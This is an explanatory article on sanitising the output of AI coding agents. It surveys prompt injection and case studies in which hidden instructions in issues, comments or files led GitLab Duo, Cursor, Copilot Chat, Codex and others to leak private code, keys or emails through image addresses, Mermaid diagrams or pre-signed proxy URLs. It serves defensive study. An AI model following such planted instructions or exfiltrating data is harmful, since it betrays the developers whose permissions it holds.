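# Sanitising the output of AI coding agents against prompt injection, unwanted interface actions and insecure code

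## What a coding agent produces and what sanitising it means

An AI coding agent, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor, is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change code, run commands or use a development environment. A developer asks for something in ordinary language, such as a fix for a failing test, and the agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A surrounding program runs the function and returns the result, called the tool output, which the model reads before producing the next call. The model produces only text, which other programs display, run, load or store. Output sanitisation means checking, altering or blocking that text before they do.

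A coding agent's output needs sanitising because much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions into the system, and indirect when they are in content that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early study of the indirect form, published when few people used coding agents.

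### How planted text reaches the agent

On many public software projects, anyone can post an issue, which is a bug report or request. When a developer asks an agent to deal with an issue, the agent fetches its text into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. If that text contains an instruction to the agent, the model may follow it. Such instructions can also appear in source file comments, web pages that the agent opens to check documentation, and the output of any tool that returns text from outside. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds pull requests (proposed code changes), a project's recorded history, and the rules files in which teams keep standing instructions for their agents.

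Malicious instructions can reach a coding agent in many ways. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, catalogued 42 attack techniques. Agents also load "Skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, and even a Skill written in good faith may fetch a page that an attacker controls. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published Skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Such references leave agents open to attack, but the survey figure doesn't show how many attacks took place.

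A planted sentence is dangerous because the agent normally acts with the developer's authority. It runs as a process under the developer's account, so the operating system and any service for which the developer has stored a login let it do whatever the developer may do. NVIDIA describes these tools as running "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". A stranger with no access to a company's private code can still write an issue, and the agent that reads the issue can open that code. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported a case of this kind in Microsoft's service for hosting code and planning work, where hidden text could steer an agent to sensitive data using the developer's permissions.

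Many tools ask the developer to approve each risky action. NVIDIA's security team considers this the most common safeguard but a fragile one, because developers who face repeated requests start approving them without reading.

### The outputs and the programs that receive them

An agent's text has no effect until a program displays, runs, loads or stores it. The same text can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another, so it helps to list each type of output with the programs that receive it.

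| Output | Receiving component | What the component does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | The renderer in a chat window or terminal | Turns markup into formatted text, links, images and diagrams | It loads an image from an attacker's address |
| Tool arguments and commands | The tool, or the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) | Runs the function or command | It deletes files or sends them elsewhere |
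| Files | The editor and its extensions | Opens the files and obeys those that hold settings | It changes a setting or starts a task |
| Interface descriptions | The client, the program in which the user works | Draws buttons, forms and panels from structured data | It shows a control that misleads the user |
| Code | The build, which compiles and tests the software | Turns the code into a running program | It ships a vulnerability |

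Several entries in the last column are unwanted interface actions, which the development tool takes because of model output and without the user asking for them. Images are the clearest case. To display an image, a browser requests it from the address in the markup, and that address can include other text. If an injected instruction leads the model to add private data to the address, the request sends that data to whoever runs the server, without the user clicking anything. In 2025, researchers used this method to extract private source code from GitLab Duo, the assistant in GitLab's code-hosting service.

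One piece of output can also pass through several components. For example, a code sample appears in the chat window, the agent saves it to a file, the editor opens the file, and the build compiles it. A check that makes the sample safe to display does not make it safe to run.

### OWASP's name for the weakness

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of security risks for applications that use language models. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the weakness as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's outputs before they pass to other components and systems. Whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so a program that acts on raw output gives that person indirect access to the program's functions. OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, in which people trust a wrong answer. A correct answer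 can still contain markup that a browser should not run.

OWASP's central advice is to "treat the model as any other user" and check its responses before they reach any function that acts on them. Web developers have long done this with text that visitors type into forms. The conditions that OWASP lists as making the weakness worse include a model with more privileges than its users should have and an application open to indirect prompt injection. A coding agent that works on public issues under a developer's account nearly meets both conditions.

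Improper output handling moved from fifth place (LLM05) to tenth (LLM10:2026) in the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, while prompt injection remains first. The new ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Despite its lower rank, the entry is broader than before. It now covers terminals and editors that act on control codes in the text they display, and renderers that fetch outside resources automatically. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* adds that it also includes the insecure code that assistants write at scale.

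MITRE, the American organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has a similar entry but is less sure that the problem is new. MITRE's *CWE-1426* covers products that fail to validate the output of generative AI, and it discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under that heading. If a program should have escaped the output and did not, an older entry on escaping fits better; if the program fed the output straight into something that executes code, there is an older entry for that too. Practice has not entirely followed. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three flaws under the discouraged heading, among them CVE-2025-62453 in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. (A CVE is a public identifier for a recorded software vulnerability.)

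### The methods

Escaping replaces each character that has a special meaning in the receiving language with a code that stands for the same character as plain text. The text stays complete, but the receiving component no longer treats any of it as commands. Removing elements is more selective, because the sanitiser parses the markup, discards only the parts that can do something, such as scripts, and passes on the rest. For web pages, OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends the software library DOMPurify and warns that developers must keep it up to date, because researchers regularly find ways past such libraries. Any program that alters the text after sanitising can also make it unsafe again.

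A sanitiser can decide what to discard using an allowlist, which permits only the items on it, or a denylist, which blocks only the items on it. An item that nobody anticipated will get past a denylist but not an allowlist. Allowlists cause everyday annoyance, however, because they also block harmless items that nobody remembered to add.

Schema validation suits structured output such as tool calls. A schema formally specifies which fields a message must have, what type each field holds and which values it may take. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* advises developers to check output against the expected format before passing it on. If a tool expects a line number, the validator can reject anything but a whole number. File paths are harder to validate, because the path to a password file is as well formed as the path to a test.

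Unlike all of these, a classifier is itself a model, trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text to estimate how likely a new piece of text is to be an attack. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes deterministic controls, which enforce a fixed rule, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an engineer can read it and work out what it will do with an input that nobody has tried. For a classifier, the engineer can only measure how often it errs on a set of examples, and an attacker can write something unlike those examples. But a classifier can respond to meaning, so it can catch a suspicious request that breaks no rule about characters or addresses. The Forum recommends using both kinds of control and not relying on detection alone.

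A deterministic rule can still be weak. A denylist of suspicious phrases is nearly useless, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly. A denylist of files is more useful, because an organisation can list which of its files are critical. NVIDIA recommends one for critical files outside the workspace (the project folder in which the agent works), and says even the user's approval should not override it.

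These methods can also operate at two different points in the agent's loop. Tool output, such as an issue, web page or test log, is input to the model. Cleaning it before the model reads it is meant to remove planted instructions or at least help the model recognise them as foreign. Sanitising what the agent emits happens after the model has read everything and may have followed a planted instruction. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example of each. Some developers clean the input by transforming untrusted text so that its origin is obvious to the model. Others check the output by stopping agents from automatically fetching addresses that are not already publicly indexed, which works whether or not the model has followed a planted instruction.

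### A worked example

An agent that has finished a task might reply with one sentence containing HTML, the markup language of web pages. The HTML tags mark one word as bold.

| Treatment | Text that reaches the chat window | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | `The build <b>passed</b>.` | The build **passed**. |
| Escaping | `The build &lt;b&gt;passed&lt;/b&gt;.` | `The build <b>passed</b>.` |
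| Removing the element | `The build passed.` | The build passed. |

In the first row, the browser processes the text from left to right until it reaches a left angle bracket. In HTML that character opens a tag, so the browser treats what comes next as a command instead of text to display. The command here is for bold type, so the browser applies it and doesn't show the brackets.

Escaping replaces each angle bracket with a code. When the browser reads `&lt;`, it displays a left angle bracket instead of opening a tag, so the reader sees the markup as text and it has no effect. OWASP lists five characters that need this treatment in the body of a page: the two angle brackets, the two kinds of straight quotation mark and the ampersand. The program has to replace the ampersand first, because every code begins with one and replacing it last would damage the codes already written.

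Bold type is harmless, but the browser would also have acted on a tag for an image or a script, and escaping prevents that with the same five replacements. The second row shows the drawback of escaping. Agents use formatting for lists, headings and code, and a chat window that escaped everything would lose all of it. The usual compromise is to remove elements using an allowlist that keeps bold type and lists but excludes images and scripts.

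The right treatment also depends on where the text is placed. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University notes that an HTML attribute, a style rule, a web address and a script each need a different escape, and that in some positions no escape makes untrusted text safe. Sometimes two parsers read the same text in succession, and the first turns the escape codes back into the original characters, leaving them unprotected when the second reads them. For this reason, OWASP advises developers to escape text as close as possible to the point of display, where they know which language will interpret it and don't have to guess, as they would with a general filter applied earlier.

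### Why a prompt cannot be escaped

Escaping works on HTML because every browser follows the same published rules about which characters open a command and which are text. SQL, the language programs use to query databases, allows an even cleaner separation through parameterised queries. Without one, a program looking up a customer called O'Brien might paste the name straight into its query. An apostrophe ends a piece of text in SQL, so the database would take "O" as the name and try to read the rest as part of the command. That query would merely fail, but an attacker could enter a value that adds a command of its own, which is called SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap where the name belongs. The database settles the command's structure and treats the name only as a value to compare with other values, so the name can't become a command, whatever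 characters it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because prompt injection may have no cure like the one for SQL injection. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions and the stranger's text are both simply part of that sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. Escaping every bracket and quotation mark in the CV would not stop this attack, because the hidden sentence consists of ordinary words and works through their meaning.

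Developers can make injection harder by marking off the untrusted part of a prompt with tags, or by training models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures lower the odds of injection, but argues that they impose a distinction the underlying technology does not make. David C bases this on how the models work rather than on an experiment, and says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. Others largely agree. According to Respan, the 2026 OWASP list finds no clean equivalent of a parameterised query for prompts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that ordinary injection exploits a parser's failure to keep code and data apart, whereas nobody has defined such a separation for Skills.

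David C would rather think of the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in this account, "inherently confusable", so the effort should go into fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do once it is confused. The 2026 OWASP list similarly advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and restricting what its outputs can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

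MITRE's entry likens many prompt injection flaws to "second-order" SQL injection, in which hostile text reaches the database through an intermediate store. This is compatible with David C's objection, which holds for the model's input because that input isn't parsed by a formal grammar. MITRE's comparison concerns the model's output, which often goes to a browser or database that does use one. Established defences such as escaping work as well there as they did before, because an escaped bracket is treated as plain text regardless of who wrote it.

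Escaping does not work for commands and code. A shell has a strict grammar, but an agent's job is to write commands for it, and a command escaped into plain text would do nothing. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers never to execute a model's output automatically. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it would stop a coding agent from doing its job. As NVIDIA observes, such agents execute arbitrary code by design, writing a program, running it and learning from the result. A sanitiser for commands therefore has to determine whether the agent may carry out each instruction, as well as distinguish instructions from data. Checking the grammar is not enough, because a harmful command can be just as grammatical as a useful one.

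## GitLab Duo and Cursor: cleaning the markup and diagrams in a reply

A chat reply should be easier to sanitise than a command, because the chat window only has to display it and web developers already have good tools for cleaning markup. GitLab was using one of these tools in early 2025, when researchers at the software security company Legit Security extracted private source code from GitLab's assistant, Duo. A few months later another researcher found that diagrams could leak data from the code editor Cursor, and Cursor's first fix missed some of the ways to do it.

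### How private code left GitLab Duo

GitLab Duo runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers questions about code, issues and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). To give a useful answer, it reads everything on the page the user is asking about, including text from strangers. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes tests in which researchers planted instructions in merge request descriptions, commit messages, issues, comments and source files. Duo responded to the instructions in all of these places, and also responded when the researchers hid the text from people viewing the page.

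Duo has the user's permissions, so it can open merge requests in the user's private projects, even ones the user isn't viewing. The researchers hid an instruction in a source file of a public project, telling Duo to fetch the code changes from a private merge request and encode them in the address of an image on an outside server. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched the private changes and included the image in its answer. The user's browser then sent the private code to the outside server when it loaded the image.

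The main demonstration involved source code, but Duo can also read confidential issues. Legit Security points out that these may include reports of unfixed security flaws, which would be worth more to an attacker than most code.

### What DOMPurify removes and what it keeps

GitLab passed Duo's replies through DOMPurify, the library that OWASP recommends for cleaning HTML. DOMPurify's developers built it to prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run in someone else's web page. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* gives an example with an italic phrase and an image, where the image carries a script that runs if it fails to load. DOMPurify removes the script and keeps the italics and the image.

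By that standard, DOMPurify is right to keep the image, because it has no script attached. Legit Security found that DOMPurify also keeps links and forms by default. Its default settings are an allowlist, but the developers designed the list to stop scripts.

The same defaults work well for comments that visitors type into a website. A commenter can include an image, but its address can contain only what the commenter already knew, so loading it reveals little more than that somebody read the comment. Duo's replies came from a model that had just processed private code. An attacker could get that model to write an image address containing information the attacker did not have, and loading the image would then leak that information.

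Developers can choose a shorter list of allowed elements. One of DOMPurify's demonstrations permits only paragraphs and their text. But a list of elements can only permit all images or refuse them all. To keep images from GitLab's own servers and refuse all others, a program also has to check the address in each image element.

### Cleaning a reply before it is complete

Language models produce text piece by piece, and most chat windows display each piece as it arrives, which is called streaming. The Legit Security researchers noticed that a word in one of Duo's answers changed style while the rest of the answer was still coming in. They concluded that the chat window was converting Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, into HTML before it had the whole answer.

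This makes sanitising harder because later text can change the meaning of earlier text. In Markdown, a pair of backticks marks a code sample, which the reader should see exactly as written, while a single backtick is an ordinary character. An assistant explaining how to make text bold might send this:

| Received so far | How a Markdown parser reads it |
|---|---|
| `` Use `<b> `` | A stray backtick, then an HTML tag that starts bold type |
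| `` Use `<b>` for bold. `` | A code sample, which the reader sees as text |

When the first part arrives, the second backtick is still missing, so the parser treats the tag as real HTML. The next pass corrects this, and the reader may see a brief flicker if the tag was for bold type. But if the tag was for an image, the browser may already have sent its request, and correcting the display does not recover the data sent with it.

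Google's *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (Chrome for Developers, 2025) covers part of this problem for web developers. It warns against sanitising each piece of a streamed reply separately, because a dangerous tag can begin in one piece and end in the next. It recommends checking all the text received so far whenever a new piece arrives, and abandoning the reply as soon as the sanitiser removes anything. It also suggests using a parser that holds back ambiguous characters until their meaning is clear. A lone asterisk, for example, could begin a list item, italics or bold type.

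Following this advice would not have been enough to protect GitLab. Its sample code runs DOMPurify with default settings and stops if DOMPurify removes anything, but DOMPurify does not remove ordinary images. The sample also runs this check before converting the Markdown to HTML, when an HTML sanitiser still treats an image written in Markdown as plain text.

In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* described a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's email and files. Microsoft's safeguard failed only because it ran too late. It wrapped the finished reply in a code block so that the browser would show any HTML as text. While the reply was still streaming, however, the browser treated the HTML as live and sent an image request containing the title of one of the victim's emails. The attack began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, and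 it also relied on a Bing address that Microsoft's rules allowed as an image source. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis advises developers to sanitise output at the moment of display instead of afterwards, much as OWASP advises them to escape text as late as possible.

Microsoft's safeguard would have worked if it had run in time, but GitLab's would probably have failed anyway, because DOMPurify's default settings allow external images even in a complete reply. According to Legit Security, streaming allowed the page to render HTML from the model and the default settings left the image in place, so GitLab had to deal with both problems.

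Some newer software avoids the first problem by showing any HTML in a reply as plain text. The Markdown renderer from TanStack, a project that publishes open-source libraries for web developers, escapes raw HTML by default, even during streaming. Its documentation leaves the policy on outside links and images to the developer of each application. Without such a policy, a chat window that uses the renderer could still leak data through Markdown images.

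### GitLab's fix

Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025 and published its account on 22 May, after GitLab had confirmed and fixed the problem. Duo no longer renders elements such as images and forms if they point to a domain outside GitLab's.

GitLab's fix addresses the timing problem by cleaning links inside the chat window before the browser renders them. In its test cases, Duo has to produce links in several notations, inside and outside code blocks, some with confusing combinations of backticks and backslashes. Simon Willison's commentary *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, which shares its title with the original report, describes a new function that restricts links and images to trusted domains. GitLab's notes on the code list these domains as the documentation site, the address of the particular GitLab installation, and gitlab.com, which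 the developers had hard-coded and planned to remove later.

The researcher joaxcar suggested an allowlist of this kind to GitLab in March 2024, eleven months before Legit Security's report. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) showed that a planted comment could make Duo present a harmless-looking link with the contents of a private issue in its address. The attack was weaker than the later one, because the victim had to click the link and the injection succeeded only about one time in three. joaxcar thought GitLab would struggle to stop the injection itself but could easily restrict the links by refusing to render them, permitting only listed domains, or warning users before they left the site. One of the test cases in GitLab's 2025 fix closely follows joaxcar's attack.

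The fix does not address what Duo says in plain text. Legit Security also got Duo to recommend a malicious JavaScript package in suggested code and to describe a malicious merge request as safe. Neither attack needs an image or a link, and a filter that checks markup would allow "this change is safe to merge" whether or not it was true. Scanning the suggested code may catch a bad package, but not a false assurance that misleads the human reviewer, who has the authority to accept the change.

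GitLab told Legit Security that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the HTML problem, but Legit Security describes only the HTML fix in any detail. If David C is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, the prompt injection fix makes Duo less likely to follow a planted instruction but doesn't rule it out, and Duo's reply could still contain misleading text when it follows one.

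### Diagrams in Cursor

Mermaid is a language for describing diagrams. A writer names the boxes and the arrows between them, and a renderer draws the picture. Cursor's chat window automatically renders any Mermaid text in a reply, which helps developers see how the parts of a program fit together.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found that Cursor would load an image from another server when he put it in one of these diagrams. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes two demonstrations. Both can start when a developer asks Cursor to explain a source file with instructions hidden in a comment. In the first, the agent searched the project for API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services), then drew a diagram containing an image with a key in its address. The second sent out Cursor's "memories", notes the editor keeps about the developer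 between sessions.

A user watching the screen would have had little chance to notice the attack because, as Rehberger points out, the diagram simply appears. In some earlier attacks, the long address appeared in the chat as the model wrote it.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor fixed it a week later and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) records it as CVE-2025-54132. Tenable's *Security Updates for Microsoft Visual Studio Products 17.14.17 (October 2025)* lists the same CVE among the flaws addressed by an October update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022, so the problem extended beyond Cursor.

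Cursor's first fix was incomplete. A second record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), appeared on 3 October 2025 and covers diagrams in version 1.6 and earlier. It attributes the flaw to bypasses that the first fix had not covered, but does not describe them, and lists version 1.7 as the fix. Users who had updated to version 1.3 therefore remained vulnerable until they installed version 1.7.

The two records have different severity scores, 4.4 and 5.9 out of 10, for nearly the same flaw. The scores differ only because the attacker is assumed to have high privileges in the first record and none in the second. The second assumption fits Rehberger's demonstration better, because the attacker there only had to get a file in front of a developer. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of either flaw.

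### One format inside another

A reply with a diagram passes through several parsers. The Markdown parser finds a block labelled as Mermaid, treats its contents as code and passes them on unchanged. The Mermaid renderer then reads those contents using its own grammar, which allows HTML in a box's label. Finally, the browser reads the renderer's markup, and there is no image for it to load before this stage.

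A filter that searches each reply for Markdown images will miss an image loaded by a Mermaid diagram, because the reply contains only a code block. An HTML sanitiser that runs before the diagram is drawn will also miss it, because text in a code block is supposed to be harmless. The image can therefore load even when both checks work as intended. SEI's warning about two parsers reading the same text in succession applies here, although a Mermaid block is meant to go to a second parser.

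Developers can sanitise each renderer's output after the last conversion and before it reaches the browser. To do this, they need to know every format the chat window can draw and every feature of those formats that can load external content. A new version of a diagram library may add a feature that nobody has checked. Cursor's second CVE suggests that this list is hard to complete, even for one format and with a known attack to test against.

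The alternative is to control the request instead of the text that causes it. All of these attacks end with a program contacting an outside server, whether the image began as Markdown, HTML or part of a diagram. A rule that restricts these requests works without having to interpret Mermaid, but deciding which servers to trust is difficult.

### Image leaks since 2023

The method was two years old when Cursor had to deal with it. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) credits it to Roman Samoilenko, who noticed that ChatGPT would display an image from any address and that the address could contain text from the conversation. In Samoilenko's version, the victim had to copy text from a web page that added hidden instructions to it, then paste the result into ChatGPT.

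Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, could read the web page a user was viewing without the user pasting anything. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Rehberger showed that a comment or advertisement on a page could send other text from that page to an outside server. Microsoft received the report on 8 April 2023 and had a fix in place by 15 June. Part of the fix was a Content Security Policy, a rule sent with a web page that tells the browser which addresses it may load content from. The policy still allowed images from a few Bing domains because Bing Chat could create pictures.

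Anthropic fixed the same leak in Claude that year, while OpenAI at first declined to act, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. In December 2023 OpenAI began checking with one of its servers that each image was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this check "half-baked" because the iPhone app did not yet have it and an attacker might disguise the data well enough to pass it. Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called the fix imperfect but a step in the right direction.

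The same flaw then appeared in coding tools. GitHub Copilot Chat had it in June 2024, and GitHub responded by refusing images from untrusted domains. Willison (2024) listed five earlier products with the flaw, including Google Bard and Amazon Q, and argued that any chat interface has it if it handles private data and untrusted text and displays Markdown images. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that in 2025 GitHub went further and disabled images in the website version of Copilot Chat, after an attack through GitHub's own image service.

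In August 2025 Rehberger published a report on a different AI tool's security nearly every day. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, counted ten products or product families by the middle of the month, though not all of those reports concerned images. One that did, Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, describes a data leak through images in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Rehberger did not need a new attack, because a demonstration built long before also worked on Amp. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes the same leak in a coding agent with more than two million downloads, where it could expose files of passwords and keys on the developer's machine. *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports that the security firm VerSprite found the leak in Continue, an assistant for Visual Studio Code, and that the developers have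 repaired it.

Companies disagree on whether this is a flaw. Late in 2025 a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, could leak data through Markdown images, and Google classed this as intended behaviour, according to a post quoted by Willison. Yet Google's Gemini assistant has a sanitiser that detects and blocks images from outside addresses. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, contrasts Gemini with Copilot Chat, saying Microsoft did not consider the leak there a vulnerability and did not commit to fixing it. Developers therefore cannot assume that two products share this protection, even if the same company makes both.

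### New cases in 2026

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January, describes ChatGPT's safeguards against leaks through web addresses. Four months later, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT still automatically loading images from web pages it had just summarised and showing their links as live links in its reply. Permiso's main concern was phishing, because users may trust a link more when it appears in ChatGPT's answer.

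OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had the older problem. Its macOS desktop app displayed remote images from Markdown in the model's replies, so an instruction in anything Codex read could make the app send out API keys, source code or data from connected services. MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), published on 6 July, credits two independent reports and notes no known attacks. OpenAI's fix stops the app from loading any remote images from Markdown.

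Eclipse Theia, an open-source framework for building development environments, took another route. Its AI chat loaded images from any address, so instructions in a malicious workspace could make the agent leak private data by putting it in an image's address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22551* (2026) dates the public advisory to 18 June. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*, version 1.71.0 stops the attack by disabling AI features in workspaces that the user has not marked as trusted. The advisory mentions no change to how the chat displays images, so the leak might still work if the agent in a trusted workspace read a planted instruction from elsewhere, such as a web page. The protection also depends on how carefully developers decide what to trust, and they have to trust a workspace before they can use the AI features in it.

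PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* (April 2026) shows why checking an image's domain is not always enough. In its example, a user asks Codex to sort through some emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. Codex then produces an image whose address is a link that fills in and submits an online form controlled by the attacker. When the app tries to load the image, it sends the text of the user's other emails to that form. The form was hosted by Google, so an allowlist that included Google's domain would have let the request through. OpenAI has since fixed this leak.

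Blocking every outside image removes the need to decide which domains to trust, but it does not cover links. Checkmarx notes that an ordinary link with a secret in its address leaks the secret as soon as the user clicks it. In 2024, joaxcar's attack on GitLab Duo worked this way.

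## GitHub Copilot Chat: limiting which addresses a reply can load from

GitLab and Cursor restricted images after researchers reported leaks. GitHub had already restricted images on its website years before it added Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code on the site. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security still extracted private code from Copilot Chat using only image addresses that GitHub had approved.

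### The Content Security Policy

Browsers enforce a site's Content Security Policy, which can set separate limits for scripts, images, form submissions and other content (GitHub, 2016). GitHub's first policy, from April 2013, limited scripts and a few other things but let pages load the rest from anywhere. Its current policy blocks everything that GitHub has not listed and allows scripts from only one host, according to Report URI's *GitHub allows script from exactly one hostname*.

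Images can leak data from a page, although they seemed less urgent than scripts because they can't run code. GitHub (2017) described how an attacker who inserted a broken image tag into a page could make the browser send part of the surrounding page with its request for the image, possibly including the secret tokens that protect a user's account. GitHub therefore replaced a rule allowing images from anywhere with a list of approved domains.

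This kind of rule suits chat replies well because it controls the request rather than the markup. It also takes effect before a reply starts to arrive, so it avoids the timing problem that streaming caused for GitLab.

This defence fails if a service on the approved list can pass data to an attacker. GitHub hired the security firm Cure53 to work out what an attacker could still do after getting markup into a page, and Cure53 found two such services. Google Analytics, which counts website visits, would record text from an image request in the attacker's account. Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures, could be made to pass text to an outside server. GitHub removed both from the list. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot leak that Varonis found, the Bing address was a similar weakness because Bing's image search could fetch outside addresses.

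### The Camo proxy

GitHub could not simply refuse all outside images, because developers like to put them in issues, comments and READMEs (the introductory pages of software projects). It handles them with Camo, a proxy server that fetches each image and passes it on to the reader. Camo works in four steps:

1. When someone submits text containing an outside image, GitHub's software finds the image's address.
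2. It replaces that address with a Camo address, which contains the original in encoded form and a signature computed from it with a secret key.
3. The reader's browser requests the image from Camo, which the Content Security Policy allows because Camo is on a GitHub domain.
4. Camo checks the signature against the address, and fetches the image only if they match.

According to GitHub's *camo*, the developers originally built Camo to avoid the warnings that browsers show when an encrypted page loads an unencrypted image, rather than to prevent leaks. The same source notes that the signatures let GitHub block or slow down particular requests. GitHub's *About anonymized image URLs* gives privacy as another benefit, since the proxy hides details of the reader's browser from other users. The outside server still receives a request for the image, but from GitHub.

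The signatures became a defence against leaks when GitHub started sending Gravatar pictures through Camo as well. An attacker can't add stolen text to a signed address, because the signature would no longer match. GitHub reasoned that an attacker would need the complete original address in advance to insert a valid Camo address. The attacks Cure53 had studied all captured text the attacker had not yet seen, so the attacker could not already have had the finished address signed.

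### CamoLeak

Mayraz put instructions in the description of a pull request, using a GitHub feature that hides comments from people reading the page but not from Copilot Chat. When anyone asked Copilot about the pull request, the hidden text influenced its reply. Copilot also had that person's permissions, so the instructions could make it search their private projects.

The Content Security Policy would have stopped the browser from loading an ordinary image address with private data in it, and a Camo address made up by the model would have failed the signature check. So Mayraz had GitHub sign a set of image addresses in advance, which any user can do, and included them in the hidden instructions. The private text then determined which of these addresses Copilot's reply used and in what order. The browser loaded every image from GitHub's own domain, but whoever ran the outside server could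 work out the text from Camo's requests.

In 2017, GitHub assumed that an attacker writes the markup before knowing the secret. That was true when the attacker could only insert text and wait for a browser to process it. But Copilot read the secret before writing the markup, so the attacker only had to prepare addresses for it to choose from.

In the main demonstration, Legit Security extracted the description of an unfixed security flaw from an issue in a private project. In another, Copilot searched the victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and leaked what it found. Legit Security rated the Copilot Chat flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* classes it as an incident, but cites only the researcher's demonstrations as evidence, not a theft by anyone else.

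Some accounts of CamoLeak give it a CVE number that belongs to an unrelated problem. MITRE's official record for that number, *color-name@2.0.1 contains malware after npm account takeover* (2025), describes malware in a JavaScript package.

### Removing images from the chat

GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Legit Security's account, published on 8 October, says that GitHub disabled image rendering in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* describes the fix more narrowly, saying that GitHub disallowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. The two descriptions are compatible, because a chat that displays no images can't request any from Camo. But SecurityWeek's description would also fit a filter that blocked Camo addresses and allowed other images.

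With such a filter, Copilot could still have shown a screenshot stored on GitHub's servers, much as GitLab's domain rule lets Duo show images from GitLab. But GitHub would need to know every service on its approved domains that might contact an outside server or otherwise reveal what a browser had requested. Cure53 had already found two unexpected routes through the approved list, and Camo, which GitHub had brought in to close one of them, became a third.

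In 2024, GitHub had already fixed Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code with a domain filter, as Willison reported. Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot* describes a fix that combined trusted image domains with a warning about links. Neither filter would have stopped CamoLeak if GitHub's own image domain counted as trusted.

Copilot Chat loses little by not displaying images, because it mostly answers in text and code. A developer who wants to see a diagram or screenshot from a project can open the file. Users can also still show images to Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot vision is generally available* (2026), subscribers on every plan can now attach images and PDFs to a chat on github.com. An attached image travels from the user to the model, so displaying a reply about it need not involve a request to a stranger's server. The same fix would have been a greater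 loss for Microsoft in 2023, when Bing Chat created pictures for its users and had to display them.

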